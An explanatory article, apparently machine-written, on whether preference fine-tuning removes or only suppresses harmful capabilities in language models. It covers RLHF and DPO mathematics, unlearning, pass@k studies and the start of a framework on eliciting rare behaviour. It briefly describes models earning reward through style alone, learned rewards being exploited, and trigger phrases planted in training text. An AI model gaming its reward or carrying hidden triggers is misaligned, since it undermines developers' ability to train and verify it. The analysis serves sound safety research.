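# What preference fine-tuning can and cannot remove from a pretrained model

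## Pretraining, preference fine-tuning and what it means to remove something

Preference fine-tuning is one of the later stages in training a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer first trains a network to predict text, using a collection that includes much of the public web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In preference fine-tuning, people or another model compare responses, and training then makes the preferred kind of response more likely and the other kind less likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

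Developers use preference fine-tuning for two purposes that are easy to confuse. They want a model to do what its users ask, and they want it not to help with a poisoning, insult people or make up facts. Success at the second is harder to judge because the base model has already learned chemistry, insults and falsehoods. A well-behaved assistant may have lost these things, or it may still have them and show them less often.

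### What predicting text teaches

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip maker AMD trained a model with 16 billion weights on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. By the end of training, the average loss had fallen to roughly 1.7, which means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 18%, out of a vocabulary of nearly 129,000 tokens.

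A network becomes good at predicting text by learning whatever makes text predictable, including grammar and facts. Learning some chemistry helps it predict the next line of a laboratory protocol, and learning how abuse goes helps it predict the next post in an abusive forum thread. The training objective rewards both equally. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

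Developers filter their data, usually with rules about web addresses or lists of bad words, but *Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes that toxic text still gets through. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found harmful content throughout Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three web collections that many developers train on. It also measured how often pretrained models produce toxic text. Averaged over the same models, the rate was about 10% after neutral openings, 12% after passive ones and 76% after provocative ones.

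Those figures show why it matters to separate a capability from a disposition. A capability is what a model can do when prompted well or briefly trained to do it, whereas a disposition is what it tends to do without being steered either way. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not write them. And if half of all people believe some misconception, a model should be able to describe it without asserting it in half of its answers. The paper describes preference fine-tuning as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities, and such selection need not reduce either.

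### The pipeline, step by step

A base model makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

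Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in three steps, following the pattern set by InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3 in 2022. The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write them, and the SFT set had about 13,000 prompts. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that, as Lambert explains, developers normally count only the tokens of the response. They also wrap each turn of the conversation in special markers, so that the model learns to answer as an assistant after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

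Next comes the reward model, a second network that gives a response a single score. It learns from comparisons, which people often find easier to supply than good answers of their own. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model turns scores into predicted choices with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt *x* and two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂ with scores *r*, the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ is

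$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%, whether both responses are excellent or both are dreadful. Fitting the reward model means choosing weights that make the choices people made as probable as possible. Those choices are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

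In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes responses to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Left to itself this would go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and text that drifts far enough away can earn a high score for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. The model in training, written π, has to maximise

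$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the SFT step, and β sets how much the penalty weighs.

The KL divergence in the penalty term measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can be estimated by sampling many responses from the new model, dividing the probability that the new model gives each one by the probability that the reference model gives it, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. If the models are identical, the result is zero. Suppose the reference model opens its answers with "Sure" 10% of the time and with "Certainly" the other 90%. A new model that uses each half the time has a divergence of about 0.5 on this choice, and one that always says "Sure" has a divergence of 2.3. Either change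 improves the training objective only if it raises the reward by more than β times the divergence.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a shortcut to the same goal. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this objective has an exact solution to rewrite the reward in terms of the model itself: a response counts as rewarded to the extent that the model has made it more probable than the reference model does. That leaves one loss, computed directly on pairs of a preferred response *y*_w and a rejected response *y*_l:

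$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ converts a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Developers don't need a separate reward model or new responses during training, but the model learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF uses responses that the model has just written. Liu and colleagues used 150,000 pairs, each comparing a strong model's reasoning with a much weaker model's. Such pairs contain plenty of information about quality, but whether they contain any about harm depends on the prompt.

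### What changed in InstructGPT

The pipeline succeeded in getting a model to do what people ask. OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3. The training run took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

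Truthfulness improved as well. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

The results for toxicity were different. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training gave users better control over the model's ability to write toxic text but did not remove it. Ouyang and colleagues described their models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". They had told their contractors to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something harmful, so it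 would be unfair to call this a failed attempt at removal, and the experiment cannot show what happens when the comparisons consistently penalize harm.

### A recipe from 2026

Later recipes have more stages and depend less on new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned an openly available base model with 106 billion weights into an assistant in eight stages. SFT alone used 9.01 million examples and took about 13 days on 512 graphics processors. Six stages of reinforcement learning followed, for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. The reasoning and coding stages came first because their rewards come from automatic checks that are hard to game, such as whether a program passes its tests.

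RLHF came last because the team regarded a learned reward as especially easy to exploit and wanted to train against it only briefly. The team used an existing open reward model and 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and collected no human judgements of its own. Chang and colleagues say they included the stage because responses had grown longer without becoming more useful and because no earlier stage explicitly checked final responses for harmful or incoherent content.

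The results they report concern the first reason. On Arena-Hard v2, where a model judge compares answers to difficult open-ended prompts, the win rate rose from 83% to 89% on the hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. The benchmarks cover instructions, reasoning, coding, search and tool use, and none of them measures harmful responses. Leading commercial models may well involve more safety work than this one company's open recipe, but Lambert points out that their makers have not published their full training process.

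### Four kinds of inheritance

What a model carries over from its training text comes in at least four kinds, and they call for different tests.

- Knowledge is the plainest. A model may have learned which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, a fact that serves a safety leaflet and a poisoner equally well.
- A skill is something the model can do with material it has never seen, such as writing a persuasive letter. The letter may ask for a donation to a hospital or for somebody's bank details.
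- A disposition is a tendency, like that of the dinner guest who praises every dish. A model with this tendency agrees with whatever its user has just said.
- A triggered behaviour appears only after a particular cue. Text that opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" tends to stay formal and to end with "Yours faithfully".

The marker that opens the assistant's turn is also a trigger, but a harmless one that developers install on purpose. A more worrying trigger is a phrase somebody has planted in the training text to set off behavior the model otherwise never shows. Ordinary testing will miss this behavior unless a tester happens to use the phrase.

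Knowledge and skills are both capabilities, and in practice they overlap. For example, carrying out a difficult chemical synthesis requires knowing facts about reagents and being able to work out why a step failed.

### Three things "removed" can mean

Suppose a user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model declines. That one refusal fits three different states of the model.

A behaviour is suppressed when it has become rarer on the tested inputs, but some other input or a little further training brings it back. For example, the model may decline a plain question but answer when the same request is part of a story.

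Removal can also be behavioural, which means that no possible input brings the behaviour out. The model never gives the answer, even though its weights still hold the chemistry.

The third possibility is erasure, where the weights no longer contain the capability. Relearning it therefore takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Researchers make similar distinctions in work on machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing information from a model from suppressing it in the model's outputs. A survey, *SoK* (2025), sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove information or suppress it, and warns that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. *Position* (2026), a paper against the loose use of the word "unlearning", uses a model retrained without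 the data as its standard. Training a model to refuse does not count as unlearning by that standard, however reliably the model refuses.

Observing outputs cannot establish that a capability has been removed from a model's behaviour, or that it has been erased. Behavioural removal is a claim about every input, so a single counterexample refutes it and no number of refusals proves it. Testing for erasure requires a relearning test, which involves training the model briefly on related material and measuring how fast the capability returns. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, instead adjusted internal features in models that had supposedly unlearned something. Most of the 12 unlearning methods tested left information that this adjustment could largely restore. Jang worked with image classifiers, so the result suggests that unlearned language models may also retain recoverable information,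 but it doesn't measure how much.

The three senses of removal cannot be ranked so that each guarantees the weaker ones. After a procedure has been erased, a model might still work it out from general chemistry or repeat it from a document the user pastes in, so erasure does not guarantee behavioural removal. *Position* makes the related point that even the retrained model may give the unwanted answer some probability if the information survives elsewhere in the data. Behavioural removal without erasure might satisfy a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls all further training. It offers much less protection once the weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can train the model again.

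Erasure may not be the right aim for dispositions such as flattery. The developer wants the model not to flatter, and a model that can recognise flattery well enough to avoid it can probably also write it.

### Two claims about preference fine-tuning

A common claim is that a model's abilities come from pretraining, and that later stages such as preference fine-tuning mainly adapt it to instructions and bring those abilities out in a usable form. Lambert calls this the elicitation theory. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a stronger claim, that alignment mostly teaches a model which format to use with its users. Lambert rejects this hypothesis, and expects even the elicitation theory to be true only for lighter training than the leading laboratories now do.

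The other claim is that preference fine-tuning can make a model safe. The strength of this claim depends on which sense of removal is meant. If "safe" means that the model rarely gives harmful answers to the requests people usually send, suppression is enough. If it means that the model will never explain how to make the nerve agent, behavioural removal is required. If that must still be true after someone else has retrained the weights, the capability has to be as hard to restore as it would have been to teach from scratch.

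## How much of preference fine-tuning is teaching a model to follow instructions

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it a format for its answers. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. For example, a base model could continue a question about back pain with a forum quarrel or with a doctor's reply. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning mostly makes the model choose the doctor's reply, which it could already write. A small set of examples should then be enough, and they tested this by training on very little data.

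### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMa on 1,000 prompts and responses, using SFT and no preference fine-tuning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the others in the voice of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

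This result is good evidence that a base model needs little training to become a presentable assistant, but much weaker evidence about where capabilities come from. The prompts were mostly open-ended requests, such as planning a trip, and a reader comparing two answers to such a request notices tone and structure more easily than a mistake. Although 1,000 examples can teach a format, a much longer training run could also teach other things.

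Thirteen of LIMA's training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit.

### What more data adds

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) evaluated models on tests with right answers instead of by human preference. The researchers fine-tuned base models from three families on 100 to as many as 10,000 examples, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied it by roughly the same factor, without the early plateau that the hypothesis predicts. When they sorted the models' mistakes, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples,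 while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

One of their comparisons shows how badly a preference test can mislead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. Preference fine-tuning relies on judgements of this general kind, so a model may be able to earn a good deal of reward through style alone.

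These results are evidence against the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance, but they don't show where the ability came from. Raghavendra and colleagues allow that a base model might already be able to do the arithmetic but need thousands of examples to do it reliably. Their experiments, like LIMA's, also used SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about preference fine-tuning.

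### How much fits into the last layer

A more direct test uses a model that actually went through RLHF. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a final layer turns the result into a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) took the base model Llama 2, froze everything except that final layer, and trained it to reproduce the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta made from the same base. Changing only the final layer can make the model favour different words, but it doesn't change how the model relates one part of the text to another. Chen and colleagues call whatever such a change can capture "superficial knowledge".

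The results for the version with 7 billion weights were as follows.

| Test | Base model | Base model with new final layer | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 4% | 14% | 23% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score on dangerous requests (1 is harmless) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On average across this model and a larger one, the new final layer recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics, 78% in truthfulness, and all of it in safety and toxicity.

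In one example, changing only the base model's final layer made it work step by step, which helped, but did not make it as accurate as Llama 2 Chat. The question asked for the total cost of several dozen pastries. The unmodified base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. Llama 2 Chat worked out the cost of each kind of pastry in turn and reached the correct total, $694. With its final layer changed, the base model laid out the same steps and got each subtotal right, but added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894.

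The safety rows matter most for whether fine-tuning removes what a model has learned. The altered model is identical to the base model below its last layer, so it keeps whatever the base model learned there about poisons and abuse, yet it gets a perfect score on both tests. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that this knowledge has been erased, because it could also result from suppression. These results don't establish that Llama 2 Chat itself is safe only in its last layer, since Meta's training could change every layer and may have done more than these tests detect.

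### Measuring the change in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the original hypothesis left undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a length. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program may also use a model's weights free of charge, the complexity becomes

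$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\left\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\right\}$$

Here *T* is the task, δ is the score to reach, θ is the weights, and *P*_θ is a program with access to them. In these terms, the hypothesis is that with a pretrained model available, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones and counted their bits. Some contained a compressed prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or a small set of additional weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the three base models they tested had scored above 30% without help. The ability depended on pretraining. With randomly set weights, their best program brought the 7-billion-weight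 Olmo 3 to 1.1%, compared with 67.6% with the pretrained weights.

Gaining the last few points of accuracy took a far longer program. For a smaller model, SmolLM3, performance on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. This largely reconciles LIMA with Raghavendra and colleagues, because a model can reach a good score with a short program but need a much longer one to reach its best. In the finished assistants made from these base models, by contrast, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The developers' fine-tuning had already made the best performance reachable with a short program, though their training data included the training sets for these tests, which may explain part of the effect.

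All of these lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist that nobody has found, and this matters when the task is dangerous. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to ask how much a set of released weights helps with an unsafe task. By this measure, a capability is gone when having the weights no longer shortens the program, so a capability that a one-paragraph prompt can still bring out has only been suppressed.

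### What pass@k measures

A similar dispute concerns whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, usually called expansion, or makes it use its old ones more often, usually called sharpening. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a unit test replaces RLHF's reward model. Researchers study the question with RLVR because they can count right answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes preference training as teaching taste and RLVR as teaching judgement.

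The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero.

| | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 100 attempts | Trained, 1 attempt | Trained, 100 attempts |
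|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | nearly 100% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 16% | 93% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does almost three times as well as the base model when each gets one attempt. When each gets 100 attempts, the base model does far better, because it can still solve problem B and the trained model can't. This reversal is characteristic of sharpening. If training had added abilities, the trained model would stay ahead however many attempts both were allowed.

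### Sharpening in mathematics and code

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In almost every comparison, the trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model also already gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concluded that the current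 recipe mostly preserves the range of solutions a base model can find.

One objection is that a model can guess. The answer to a mathematics problem is often a small whole number, so in hundreds of attempts a bad argument will sometimes reach it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and by that measure the trained models stayed ahead at every *k*. However, guessing is unlikely to explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. They also found the same crossing in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the unit tests.

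The loss of rare solutions may also come less from reinforcement learning itself than from its usual objective, the average success rate. Under that objective, raising an easy problem from 50% to 51% counts as much as raising a hard one from 1% to 2%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an objective closer to the logarithm of the success rate, under which going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. In tests with two Qwen3 base models on four benchmarks, models trained this way beat the base model's pass@k in seven of eight cases.

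### Expansion in agents

Some of the evidence for expansion comes from agents, which act in several steps and can use what they find in one step to decide the next. In *KARL* (2026), researchers at Databricks trained a model to answer questions by searching large document collections. After three rounds of training, the better of its two attempts scored higher than the best of the untrained model's sixteen. In another run, the trained model at least sometimes solved 37.2% of the questions that the untrained model had failed in all sixteen attempts. But sixteen attempts is a small number, since a model that solves a question in 2% of its attempts will fail all sixteen 72% of the time. In the mathematics studies, the curves often crossed only after many more attempts.

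In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) allowed 64 attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person came from. Reinforcement learning raised the number of solvable questions from 77 to 81 out of 100, with five gained and one lost, while SFT on the same 200 training problems lowered it to 73. The increase is small enough to need caution, because a few questions seem to become solvable or unsolvable by chance. On mathematics questions, which the training did not include, the model gained three and lost three. Zhai and colleagues also found that the gain came from the model shifting towards strategies it already had that made better use of the retrieved text.

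*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the clearest case of expansion, in a much simpler setting. The researchers pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one step at a time. They then gave it strings to reduce to a single letter, including some for which the step-by-step solution was too long for the space allowed. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved them within 16 attempts each. It had learned to merge steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could replace "bae" with "a" directly. Because the researchers had written the rules, they could check that these shortcuts were valid and had never appeared in pretraining. They found a similar effect when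 they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

So reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the base model almost never produced, at least when the base model has the component skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer for this reason. If a base model sometimes produces complete solutions, training amplifies them. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, training may teach the combination, provided some attempts succeed. If the skills are missing, the model has to be taught them first.

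The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper attributes the sharpening reported in other studies to an earlier SFT stage, where the model had already seen solutions to the same questions. RLHF normally follows SFT, which is some reason to expect RLHF to cause sharpening too, but the experiments did not test RLHF.

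### What selection may leave behind

If fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours that a base model already has, the ones it doesn't select may still be there, only rarer. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this in small models trained on puzzle games, where they could calculate the probability of every action. When a useful but rare action never became common, reinforcement learning reduced its small probability by between a quarter and a half.

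Nobody was trying to remove that action, though, or the rare correct solutions in the pass@k studies. Harmful answers are different, because developers collect comparisons in which the harmful answer loses. Training directly against a behaviour could make it much rarer than neglect does. RLHF also differs from RLVR in its reward and usually in its penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the effects of that penalty are hard to predict. When Yue and colleagues added a small one to RLVR, success on the first attempt stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, although one might expect the penalty to preserve a model's variety.

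In the pass@k results, a trained model failed every attempt at some problems that its base model could solve. This does not show that training removed the ability, because, as Qu points out, a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. A developer who saw a harmful behaviour disappear in the same way could therefore be wrong to call it removed. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of getting through 256 attempts without giving it.

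## What the training objective allows to reach zero

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which gives the probability of every response after ideal training. For a harmful response, that probability may be tiny but is not zero. Sampling cannot show this, because a very rare response and an absent one can look the same in a sample.

For a prompt *x*, RLHF trains a model π to maximize *J*(π), the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

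### Solving the objective

Lambert derives the solution in a few steps. The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's own responses, so the reward and the penalty fit into a single average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a problem of making the average of log(π/π_ref) − *r*/β as small as possible. Subtracting *r*/β has the same effect as multiplying π_ref by e^(*r*/β) inside the logarithm. The products π_ref · e^(*r*/β) do not add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, *Z*(*x*), gives a proper probability distribution, π\*. The quantity to minimise is then

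$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\right) - \log Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore π\* itself:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A proof in *EXACT* (2026) adds that this optimum is unique for any positive β, so every other model does at least slightly worse.

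Ideal training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applied this formula almost literally, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. It sampled 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model and reweighted them by their rewards, without training the model.

Because an exponential is never zero, the optimum for a finite reward and a positive β gives some probability to every response that the reference model could give, however badly it scores. A response that the reference model could never give still has zero probability at the optimum, whatever its reward.

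### How much is left

Suppose the reference model answers a prompt harmfully 5% of the time, and every harmful answer scores one point less than every harmless one. With β at 0.1, ideal training divides the odds of a harmful answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The harmful rate falls to about 2.4 in a million, so a service that answered a billion such prompts would still give about 2,400 harmful answers.

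The result depends heavily on β. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained models with four values of β. For the same starting rate and one-point gap, those values would give the following results.

| β | Harmful answers after ideal training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 in a million |
| 0.05 | 1 in 9 billion |

The effect depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to β, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving β. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of one point means that people choose the harmless answer 73% of the time. If they chose it 99% of the time, the gap would be 4.6 points, and with β at 0.1 fewer than one answer in 10²¹ would be harmful. The objective can practically eliminate a behaviour if the reward model scores it far below the alternatives.

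The same sensitivity works against the developer when the reward model is wrong. If it scores harmful and harmless answers equally, the rate of harmful answers stays at 5%. If it scores harmful answers one point higher, ideal training at β = 0.1 raises their rate to 99.9%.

### Real training stops short

Actual training runs do not reach this optimum. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, on a text sentiment task. Both methods have the same objective, but DPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward instead of a learned one. PPO must therefore have missed the optimum. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty across many runs and found that the final reward did not change smoothly with the divergence, which suggests that training is considerably noisy.

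How much a miss matters depends on what it costs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that a model's shortfall from the best possible value of the objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimum:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y \mid x)\right)$$

For the example with a one-point gap and β = 0.1, the formula gives these shortfalls if training changes only the total share of harmful answers.

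| Harmful answers | Shortfall, in reward points |
|---|---|
| 5% (before training) | 0.045 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 2.4 in a million (the optimum) | 0 |
| None | 0.00000024 |

A model that still answers harmfully once in a thousand times has achieved 99% of the possible gain, although its harmful rate is about 420 times that of the optimum. Noise in a training run could easily hide the remaining gain of 0.0005. A high reward at the end of training is therefore poor evidence that a harmful behaviour has become as rare as the formula predicts.

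The last row of the table shows that removing the behaviour completely scores less than a millionth of a point below the optimum. A real model could therefore give fewer harmful answers than the optimal one without a noticeably lower score, so the positive-probability argument does not prove that 2,400 harmful answers per billion must remain. It does show that a model can satisfy the objective perfectly without losing the behaviour, and that eliminating the behaviour once it is very rare does not improve the score.

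### When developers drop the penalty

The derivation also needs a positive β, the weight on the KL penalty, and some current recipes have no such penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used one in 2026, but the developers of many reasoning models had removed it. Their training runs had become longer and their rewards harder to exploit. Without the penalty, a model can move further from its starting point.

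According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), the optimum concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as β approaches zero. With no penalty, the formula for π\* no longer guarantees that a harmful response keeps a nonzero probability. An ideal model would give only the highest-reward responses, so any harmful response with a lower reward would have a probability of exactly zero.

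However, a language model has a second source of positive probabilities. Its final layer gives every token a score, and the softmax function divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. As long as the scores are finite, every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, has a probability above zero, whether or not the training included a penalty.

A positive probability means almost nothing on its own. A program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 129,000 would produce a given text of 200 tokens about once in 10¹⁰²² attempts, which is positive but too small to matter in practice. As Zhao points out, a language model's probability for a whole response can also be extremely small. Positive probability therefore matters only when it is large enough for the response to appear in use, or when some input can make it large.

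Dropping the penalty also may not bring a model closer to removal in practice. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's earlier knowledge even without a KL penalty, because the model learns from responses it already produces. Recipes that drop the penalty often use rewards that check only whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful. Dropping the penalty would be riskier with a learned reward for harmlessness, which is easier to exploit than a correctness check.

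### From one prompt to every prompt

The formula for π\* applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt that makes the reference model more likely to misbehave also leads to more harmful answers after training. Pretrained models turned toxic about 76% of the time after provocative openings. If a reference model did the same, the one-point gap and β = 0.1 would reduce its rate to 1.4 in ten thousand, which is 60 times the rate for the prompt that began at 5%. Behavioural removal requires the rate to be zero at every prompt, including prompts chosen to raise it.

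Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied whether some prompt can always make a rare behaviour common. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, they consider one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness, and assume that every sentence has a true score for it between −1 and +1. They define the model's behaviour after a prompt as the average score of the next sentence it would write. A model that is nearly always polite has an average close to +1.

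The framework describes the model's output as a mixture of two distributions over text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model receives any prompt. If the mixture were an archive in which one document in a million came from a rude author and the rest came from polite ones, α would be one in a million. The weights apply to whole documents, so a rude author's document is rude throughout. Wolf and colleagues take the idea of a mixture from pretraining, where the text actually comes from many sources with different manners.

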